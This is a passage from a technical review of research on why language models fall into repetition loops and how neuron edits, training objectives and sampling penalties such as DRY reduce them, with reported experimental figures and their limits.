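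The group concluded that a model can lose its middle repetition neurons and keep its in-context learning. Their translation test gives better evidence that in-context learning survives than that repetition falls. Removing the late neurons lowered BLEU, a score for translation quality, by 4 to 12 points on Czech, and removing the middle ones lowered it by less than 1. But the share of distinct word pairs fell slightly in every condition, so by this measure removing the middle neurons didn't make the translations less repetitive.

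Removing the late neurons and the induction heads together reduced recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But if the neurons depended only on the removed heads, removing those heads would already have silenced them, and removing the neurons too would have little further effect. Either the remaining heads still pass on some of the signal, or the neurons also get it in another way.

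Traces of a loop may appear earlier in the network than either group of neurons. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in successive cycles of a loop. Their method picked out early layers, and damping some entries of the stream there cut loop rates by 57% on average. In one test, however, the loop rate was zero but the model's average output had shrunk to about five tokens, so the zero may only mean that the model had nearly stopped writing.

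### Parts of the network that oppose a repeat

The clearest evidence that neurons can oppose a repeat comes from protein language models, whose tokens are the 20 amino acids. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) tested the models ESM-3 and ESM-C on proteins in which a segment occurs twice. They hid one amino acid in one copy and had the model fill it in. The models were right about 99% of the time when the copies were identical and about 79% when they differed slightly. Induction heads in the middle layers promoted the correct amino acid by attending to the matching place in the other copy.

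The researchers also found neurons that are more active inside repeated segments, and estimated how each affects the probability of the correct answer. The average effect was often negative in the middle and late layers. So these neurons push against the repeats they respond to, whereas Hiraoka and Inui's promote them. A neuron's activity during repetition therefore doesn't show whether it promotes or suppresses the repeat. The protein researchers only estimated the effect of a group of neurons, based on single hidden positions, and didn't remove the group to see whether generated proteins became more repetitive.

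*Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM-3 tends to write long runs of a single amino acid, such as "AAAAAA", while another model, ProtGPT2, more often repeats short motifs such as "AGAGAG". ESM-3 thus falls into repeats more severely than ProtGPT2 does, even though it contains neurons that oppose them.

The same study looked for the neurons responsible by correlating each neuron's activation with a repetition score. In every layer of both models, the correlations centred on zero and no neurons stood out, so the study concludes that repetition is spread over many neurons. The correlations varied more in ESM-3, where the neurons in some layers formed two groups, one more active during repetition and one less active.

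Switching off selected neurons gave inconsistent results. In ProtGPT2, the diversity score was 0.728 before and 0.718 to 0.734 after, which is within the noise. Adding a single vector, computed from the difference between varied and repetitive proteins, to the residual stream raised the score to between 0.824 and 0.845.

This seems to contradict the small set of neurons in *Repetition Neurons*, but the two measures differ. $\Delta$ depends on the size of a neuron's activations and a correlation does not, so the same network could look concentrated by one measure and spread out by the other. Even in language models, Hiraoka and Inui estimate that the top-scoring neurons explained only about 30% of the repetition. Proteins may also behave differently because they have so few distinct tokens. Two or three identical amino acids in a row are normal, but text rarely repeats a word immediately.

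In language models, the evidence for opposition during a loop concerns attention heads. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 sentences to their first 50 characters and let Pythia models continue them, always with the most likely token. In 82% of cases the model fell into a repetition. They kept these "natural" loops and built a second prompt for each, which contained the looping text twice and nothing else. Both prompts led to exactly the same output, but the model produced it differently:

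- After the natural prompt, the repeated tokens were highly probable from the start. After the prompt with two copies, the probability began much lower and then climbed steeply.
- Two heads in Pythia-1.4B, L4H4 and L9H9, supported the loop in both cases, most strongly once the text contained two copies. Others supported only one kind of loop.
- With the copied prompt, a few heads favoured the most likely token that would break the loop, and they became more numerous and stronger with each cycle. In natural loops, no head did this to a significant degree.

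Attention heads did almost nothing to counter the loops that form by themselves, the kind people want to avoid. Mahaut and Franzon measured this by translating each head's output into token scores, without removing any heads, so the result covers only each head's direct effect.

### Why a long run of one token ends in nonsense

Some models, asked to repeat a single word indefinitely, eventually switch to unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that the cause involves the way a model recognises the beginning of a text, rather than neurons that suppress the last token.

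Many transformers attend strongly to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to help models write fluently. In LLaMA-2, most heads in the first attention layer attend to any token other than the one at the current position. The first token has no others to attend to, so it attends to itself, which marks it as first. One or two "sink neurons" in the next few layers respond to the mark by adding a very large vector to the residual stream at that position, which then attracts attention in later layers.

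In a long run of one token, almost every token a position can attend to is a copy of its own. Suppose five other tokens come before the run, and each has $e^4$, or about 55, times the attention weight of a copy. Together, the five get 96% of the attention after 10 copies, 21% after 1,000 and 3% after 10,000. As the run grows, the layer's output approaches what it would be for that token alone. Yona and colleagues proved this convergence for transformers in general and measured it in LLaMA-2. The sink neurons then respond to the repeated token as they would to the first token of a text, and the model no longer continues what it was doing.

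When the researchers set the sink neurons to zero, the oversized vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. Holding one neuron at its ordinary value for all later positions corrected the model's output in the examples they show. The explanation applies to LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral with some differences, and certain tokens, such as "dust", don't trigger the effect in LLaMA-2. These neurons add a large vector early in the network and don't lower the repeated token's logit, so this breakdown isn't evidence for or against suppression neurons.

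### Training text or network?

There are two competing explanations for why models loop. One is that they learn repetition from repetitive training text. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that more repetitive text produced more repetitive models. Hiding repeated words from the attention layers during training reduced the repetition. The other explanation is that loops come from the trained network, mainly from copying heads such as induction heads. The two can both be true, because repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form.

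Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models on a test that is closely related to doubled tokens. The model sees only two tokens, predicts the most likely next one, drops the oldest and continues. From 96 random starting pairs, the test counts how often the model ends up repeating one token forever. Four small models of similar size, all trained on the same text collection, the Pile, gave these results:

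| Model | Starts that end in one token repeated forever | Starts that end at the model's most common final token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 43% (newline) |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 5% | 46% ("side") |
| RWKV-4-169M | 0% | 47% (newline) |
| Mamba-130M | 0% | 57% ("The") |

RWKV and Mamba aren't transformers. Pythia and RWKV tend to reach a newline, but only Pythia keeps repeating it. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo held as the models grew, up to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. Training Pythia-410M on a version of the Pile with fewer duplicates lowered its figure only from 46% to 43%. The training text seems to influence which token a model reaches, and something else in the model determines whether it repeats that token.

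Vera Zúñiga cautions that comparing finished models can't refute Li's training experiment. The result also holds only for very short contexts, and in four of six models it vanished with 16 tokens of context. Nobody has shown that it predicts loops in ordinary text.

Newlines are a good place to look for suppression of the last token. GPT-Neo and Pythia differ in whether a newline predicts another newline, and a neuron that fires on newlines and makes another one less likely would produce that difference. Weight tying can't explain why Pythia repeats the newline, because its embedding and unembedding matrices are separate. Researchers could test for such a neuron by ablating single neurons in both models, though two newlines in a row are far more common than two identical words because blank lines separate paragraphs.

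### Is suppression strong enough to stop a loop?

As with doubled words, nobody seems to have switched off suppression neurons or token detectors and then counted the loops in a model's output. The closest measurements are of GPT-2's entropy neurons, late MLP layers in Llama and Mistral, and the "anti-loop" neurons in Gemma 4. Nobody appears to have recorded what OPT's token detectors do during a loop, so the claim that they prevent degenerate output is an inference from their weights.

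A single such neuron probably does little to stop a loop. In a loop of ten different tokens, each with probability 0.99, a neuron that lowered one token's logit by 1 would reduce that token's probability to 0.973 and the chance of another full cycle from 0.90 to 0.89. If ten neurons each lowered a different token's logit by 1, the chance would fall to 0.76, and the expected number of further cycles would fall from 9 to 3. This helps only if the program samples the next token. If it always picks the most likely token and the runner-up has a probability of 0.005, breaking the loop requires lowering a token's logit by more than 5.3.

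There is also little reason for training to produce neurons that stop loops. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the model overestimates in human text. When a human text has begun to repeat a sentence word for word, as in a chorus or a standard form, the rest of the sentence probably follows, so a high probability is correct. A loop in the model's own output looks the same to the network, but there the repetition is a mistake that training never penalised, so a neuron can be well calibrated on human text and still do nothing to stop a loop.

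Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it unless the probability of a repeat decreased from one copy to the next. The model then looped much less often, and its predictions of ordinary text didn't get worse. They didn't examine whether suppression neurons caused the change.

Suppression may still matter before a loop starts, when a repeat is only slightly more likely than the alternatives and a change of 1 logit can decide which token the model writes. Studies of loops can't easily detect this because they begin by collecting texts that loop, where any suppression has already failed. Texts that don't loop are better for this. Hiraoka and Inui used 100 of them to show that extra activation in repetition neurons causes loops. Running the same experiment with suppression neurons set to zero, counting doubled tokens as well as ten-token repeats,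 and comparing the result with a control set would test directly whether these neurons hold repetition back.

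## Can changing a few neurons stop repetition loops?

Changing a few neurons can make repetition loops much rarer, at least on prompts like those used to choose the neurons. The most thorough attempt is *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, in which Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues edited the weights of Google's four Gemma 4 models. Nearly all of their edits remove or reverse components that drive a loop, so the results give only indirect evidence about neurons that suppress tokens in an unedited network.

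### Eight list prompts

The eight prompts are requests to list the episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon, the Marvel films from 2008 to 2023, the noble gases, the 88 constellations, the US presidents and the member states of the EU. Each model answered each prompt with eight random seeds, both with and without its thinking mode, for a total of 128 answers per model of up to 1,536 tokens each. All 51 loops in the unedited models came from the prompts about the constellations, *Firefly* and *The Wire*.

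A program classified an answer as a tight loop if it ended with the same block of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row, and as a soft loop if it had four consecutive lines that were identical apart from list numbers, capitals and spacing. On 81 outputs that people also judged, 88% of the loops the program reported were real, and it found 82% of the real ones. Most of the loops it missed had repeated blocks that were longer than 40 tokens or varied slightly. The program didn't count isolated doubled words, so the study doesn't test whether any neuron prevents repeats like "the the".

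### Scoring neurons for and against a loop

To find the layers involved, Lazaridis and colleagues recorded a looping answer from each model. They then set the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time to zero and measured the probability of the token that continues the loop.

In E2B, the smallest model, that token was "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", with a probability of 0.99997. Removing the MLP output of layer 13 lowered the probability to 0.017, removing that of layer 15 lowered it to 0.002, and removing the attention output of layer 14 lowered it almost to zero. But when the researchers removed loop-driving neurons from layer 15, the model repeated a different constellation. The edits that worked were in layers 10 and 12, where removing outputs had almost no effect on the probability.

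Within a layer, they gave each neuron $n$ the score

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_i a_n(i)\,\frac{\partial \log p_i(t)}{\partial a_n(i)},$$

where $a_n(i)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $p_i(t)$ is the probability of the loop token there. The derivative gives the change in the token's log-probability per unit of activation. Removing the neuron changes its activation by $-a_n(i)$, so the product estimates what removal would do to the log-probability.

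Suppose a neuron has activation 3 and the derivative is −0.2. The score is +0.6, so removing the neuron would multiply the loop token's probability by about 1.8. A neuron with a positive score suppresses the loop, and one with a negative score promotes it. The formula also works for Gemma's gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, because it multiplies the activation by the derivative whatever their signs. Scoring every neuron takes only one forward and one backward pass.

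The score is a poor guide once a loop is established. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, or 0.00003 when $p$ is 0.99997, so even a neuron that lowers the loop token's logit by 5 scores only about 0.00015 at that position. The ranking therefore depends mostly on positions where the loop token is still uncertain, and these positions may differ a lot between answers.

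### Four edits

Each edit multiplies a component's output by a constant. Zero removes the component, 3 triples its effect, and a negative number reverses it.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | reverse neuron 3513 in layer 10 (× −0.8), triple neuron 3838 in layer 12 | 13 | 0 |
| E4B | remove 3 neurons in layer 18 | 14 | 2 |
| 31B | remove 1,062 neurons in layer 36 | 14 | 1 |
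| 26B | remove 3 experts in layers 21 and 22 | 10 | 3 |

In E2B, removing the three strongest loop-driving neurons in layer 10 still left 4 loops, each on a different constellation, so other neurons could keep a loop going. Fully reversing neuron 3513 (× −1) ended all 13 loops but lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 2.6 percentage points. Reversing it slightly less and tripling neuron 3838 lowered scores by at most 0.74 points on any of the five benchmarks.

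The 1,062 neurons in 31B combine the 1,000 that scored highest as loop drivers on *Firefly* with the top 100 on *The Wire*. Removing only neurons that ranked highly on both prompts left at least 9 loops in 64 answers, so the two loops depend partly on different neurons.

The 26B model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has an ordinary MLP and 128 small networks called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. The router selected the three removed experts for less than 6% of tokens before a recorded loop and for more than 60% inside it.

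### New prompts and random edits

These counts come from the same prompts and seeds that Lazaridis's group used to choose the edits. For a fairer test, they kept the edits unchanged and ran them with new seeds on six other prompts. Four were rewordings of the *Firefly*, *The Wire*, constellations and Pokémon prompts, and two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. They also made five random edits per model, each changing the same number of components in the same layers and in the same way as the chosen edits. The last column below converts the random edits' published loop rates into average counts.

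| Model | Loops in 96 answers, no edit | Chosen edit | Random edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| all four | 46 | 12 | 33.4 |

The edits in E4B and 31B clearly had an effect that random edits did not. In 26B, removing random experts worked about as well as removing the chosen ones. Random edits also cut the total by more than a quarter, either by chance or because a small disturbance is sometimes enough to keep a model out of a loop.

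All 46 loops occurred on the reworded prompts. No model looped on the states or the elements, with or without an edit. The test therefore shows that the edits carry over to new wordings and seeds, but it cannot show whether they prevent loops on new tasks.

Editing neuron 3513 alone did much worse on this test. It reduced E2B's loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers, ending five and starting three. This drop could easily be chance.

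The neuron rankings were also unstable. Lazaridis and colleagues recorded six loops each from E4B and 31B and ranked the neurons again for each loop. Between loops on the same prompt, the rank correlation averaged 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The layer with the strongest effect never matched the layer they had edited. They therefore use the score only to suggest candidates and choose among them by generating whole answers.

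### Shorter lists and endless corrections

An answer without a loop may still be bad. In E2B, the two-neuron edit lowered the average share of list items that the model produced from 0.80 to 0.70. The edit also damaged answers that had no loops. With thinking on, the unedited model had no loops on the new test, but the edit reduced the number of answers that ended naturally from 44 to 33 out of 48.

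In the two larger models, the loops partly turned into another failure, in which the model kept revising the same uncertain fact, such as the title of one episode of *The Wire*, until it ran out of tokens. Lazaridis's group saw this in many answers to the three prompts that had caused loops, with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

| Outcome of 48 answers | 31B, no edit | 31B, edited | 26B, no edit | 26B, edited |
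|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop until the limit | 26 | 12 | 17 | 10 |
| endless self-correction | 6 | 26 | 17 | 29 |
| finished | 16 | 10 | 14 | 9 |

The edits reduced the loops, but the models also finished fewer answers. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the models lack the facts needed for the lists, which no change to a loop-driving neuron can fix.

### What a reversed neuron shows

Neuron 3513 normally drives the loop. After the experimenters reverse it, it fires on the same inputs but suppresses the loop instead. This shows that changing a neuron in layer 10 can affect whether a loop forms, but not that the unedited network contains neurons that suppress loops.

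Removing the neuron changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001 at the position Lazaridis and colleagues tested. They argue that many such small changes accumulate and gradually steer the answer into the loop. But at a probability of 0.99997, lowering the logit by as much as 1.4 would also change the probability by less than 0.0001, so the neuron's effect on the logits may be quite large. Before the loop starts, when several constellations are still likely, a change of that size could decide which one the model writes.

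Neuron 3838 is closer to a natural suppressor because it has a positive score and the edit strengthens what it already does. However, the researchers added it because it reduced the damage on benchmarks, and reversing neuron 3513 had already ended every loop on the original prompts. Setting neuron 3838 to zero in the unedited model would be more informative, because an increase in loops would show that the neuron normally suppresses them. The study doesn't include this test.

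An anti-loop neuron also doesn't have to be a suppression neuron. The score includes every way a neuron affects the loop token, such as promoting a rival token or changing what a later attention head attends to. Neuron 3838 is about a third of the way through E2B, where a neuron's logit effect is an unreliable guide to what it does. Nobody seems to have checked whether it suppresses a particular group of tokens.

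### Unlikelihood training

Researchers tried to train repetition out of language models long before they looked for the neurons involved. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr).$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next token and $C$ contains every earlier token in the text except $x_t$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a single token in $C$, the gradient pushes that token's logit down twice as hard as ordinary training does.

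The penalty's gradient lowers the unwanted token's logit, but it also raises the logit of every other token, not only the correct one. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the method for this.

This version of the penalty acts only on human text, where, as with ordinary training, the model never meets its own loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage of 1,500 updates, in which the model continued passages and they penalised the repeated sequences it wrote. They measured the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that had already occurred in it, always choosing the most likely next word:

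| Text | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|
| written by people | 0.6% |
| ordinary training | 44.2% |
| penalty on human text | 28.3% |
| both penalties | 5.8% |

Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. In 82% of comparisons, crowdworkers preferred continuations from the model trained with both penalties to those from the ordinary model. The prompts came from Wikipedia articles, which rarely need to repeat text word for word, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still write a refrain or a table.

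### Repetition penalties

Most programs that run language models offer a repetition penalty, which needs no training. The usual version lowers the logit $z$ of every token already in the text, dividing it by a number $\theta > 1$ if $z$ is positive and multiplying it by $\theta$ if $z$ is negative.

Hollows (2026) points out in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* that the strength of this penalty depends on where the logits sit relative to zero, even though adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities. With $\theta = 1.3$, a token with a logit of 5 loses 1.2, but if every logit were 10 higher, the same token would lose 3.5. In GPT-2, 17% of already-used tokens had positive logits, compared with 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the same setting has different effects in different models.

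The penalty also damages text with a fixed format. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the top token has a median logit of 24.8, which a penalty of 1.3 reduces by 5.7. At that logit, a closing bracket that has already appeared loses to an unused token unless it led by more than 5.7. Hollows asked the model for JSON, which repeats brackets, commas and quotation marks. The share of answers that fitted the required structure fell from 97% to 23% at a penalty of 1.3, but only to 95.5% at 1.1.

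Lazaridis and colleagues found similar damage in code. They had Gemma 4 E4B write the same long Rust program 30 times. At a penalty of 1.30, 22 of the 30 programs ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of these contained invented or invalid code. In one, the model replaced the standard command `writeln!`, which it had already used, with `writable!`, which doesn't exist. At 1.15 all 30 were sound, and the 31B model wrote sound programs at every setting.

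### The DRY rule

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a more selective penalty that acts only on a token that would continue a repeated sequence. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe how it works. If the last $n$ tokens have appeared before in the same order, and the candidate token followed them then, DRY lowers the candidate's logit by

$$\lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

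provided that $n$ is at least $L$. With the usual settings ($\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.75$, $L = 2$), a match of two tokens costs 0.8, a match of five costs 4.3 and a match of eight costs 23. Matches can't extend across newlines, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, known as breakers, and DRY never penalises the breakers themselves.

In three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY cut the share of generated tokens that extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. An ordinary repetition penalty cut it to 8.3%. A random disturbance applied equally often left it at 12.1%, so DRY's effect depends on matching earlier sequences. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% without DRY, 92.0% with it, and 88.4% with the repetition penalty.

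Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found larger accuracy losses in smaller models. On two mathematics benchmarks, DRY lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations keep reusing the same expressions. Qwen3-4B once derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ correctly and then gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its answer. These results may differ from those of Weidmann and colleagues partly because DRY searched the last 1,024 tokens for matches in their tests and the last 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. Shortening the search window recovered 5 of Qwen's 14.2 lost points and made no clear difference to Llama's accuracy.

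DRY can also miss loops that contain a breaker, such as a newline or a colon, every few tokens, because no match can grow long and the penalty stays small. With breakers after every six tokens, DRY failed to provide a way out of 61% of the loops that had none without it, compared with 0.2% with breakers after every eight. Chen and Wang's remedy ignores breakers, counts how often the same 24 tokens have led to the same next token, and triples the penalty with each further recurrence. Replacing DRY's penalty with this one restored the accuracy on mathematics, and only one of 1,800 generated lists, tables and similar texts ended in a loop at the length limit.

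Their analysis also suggests a limit on what suppression neurons can do. Many programs sample with a rule called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 0.9 and discards the rest. If the loop token alone has a probability of 0.9, it is the only token left to choose, so sampling can't break the loop.

A probability $p$ of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, of 2.2. After 200 repetitions, the loop token's median log-odds in 11 models were between 6 and 18. Unlocking a typical position by bringing the token's probability down to 0.9 would require lowering its logit by roughly 4 to 16 more than the model's own neurons already do.

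Chen and Wang prove that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability at which a loop locks. With a maximum of 3, that probability rises from 0.9 to 0.9945. A suppression neuron resembles such a penalty because its input barely changes from one cycle of a loop to the next. The penalties that reliably end loops get stronger with each repetition, and nobody has shown that any neuron does this for the token that continues a loop.

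### Preference training

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes a training method aimed at the token that starts a loop:

1. Let the model answer hard prompts and collect the answers that loop.
2. In each, find the first token of the first repeat and mark it as rejected.
3. Mark up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that position as preferred.
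4. Train the model to favour the preferred tokens there, with a penalty for changing any other logits.

In one of Liquid AI's models, the tokens that most often started a loop were "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". The company limits how often each can appear among the rejected tokens, because a model that avoids them too strongly reasons worse. The training reduced the share of looping answers in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1%.

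Lazaridis's group compared this method with their own on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 new prompts and Liquid AI's program for detecting loops. Their edit reversed 100 neurons in layer 12.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Loops in 400 answers | Answers that ended naturally |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 181 | 95 |
| 100 neurons reversed | 104 | 166 |
| preference training, stopped early | 0 | 189 |

Preference training removed every loop, but 113 of the 181 answers that used to loop still ran to the length limit. The edit ended 111 loops and started 34 new ones. Preference training also has to stop at the right moment. After a full pass through the training examples, the model still looped on 26 prompts, and its score on grade-school mathematics had fallen from 88% to 15%.

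On Gemma 4 E4B, the order was reversed. Removing three neurons reduced loops on the new test from 18 in 96 answers to 2, while training left the count at 18. The training procedure found only about 2,000 examples, compared with 20,000 for Qwen.

### Text that should repeat

Chen and Wang tested whether a model could still repeat a passage on request, such as the same sentence eight times or a chorus after each verse. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in more than 90% of attempts without a penalty and in about 10% with DRY. On a stricter copying test, Chen and Wang's counting rule recovered about half of the successes that DRY had lost. DRY is better than the repetition penalty at preserving formatting. Weidmann and colleagues found that people comparing answers from a 7-billion-parameter model preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of cases and the repetition penalty's in 8%.

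The weight edits preserved some useful repetition. The edited E4B wrote all 30 Rust programs soundly without a repetition penalty, and the edited and unedited models together completed 127 of 128 lists of US states. But the edit to 31B seems to have disrupted a helpful pattern. When listing constellations, the unedited model would go through the alphabet in its reasoning and write "(none)" after each letter without one. It produced the complete list in 5 of 8 attempts, compared with 1 of 8 for the edited model.

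Preference training that stopped early raised most of Qwen's scores on seven benchmarks and lowered none by more than 0.2 percentage points, but none of these benchmarks requires a model to repeat a passage. Neither Liquid AI nor Lazaridis's group reports a copying test like Chen and Wang's.
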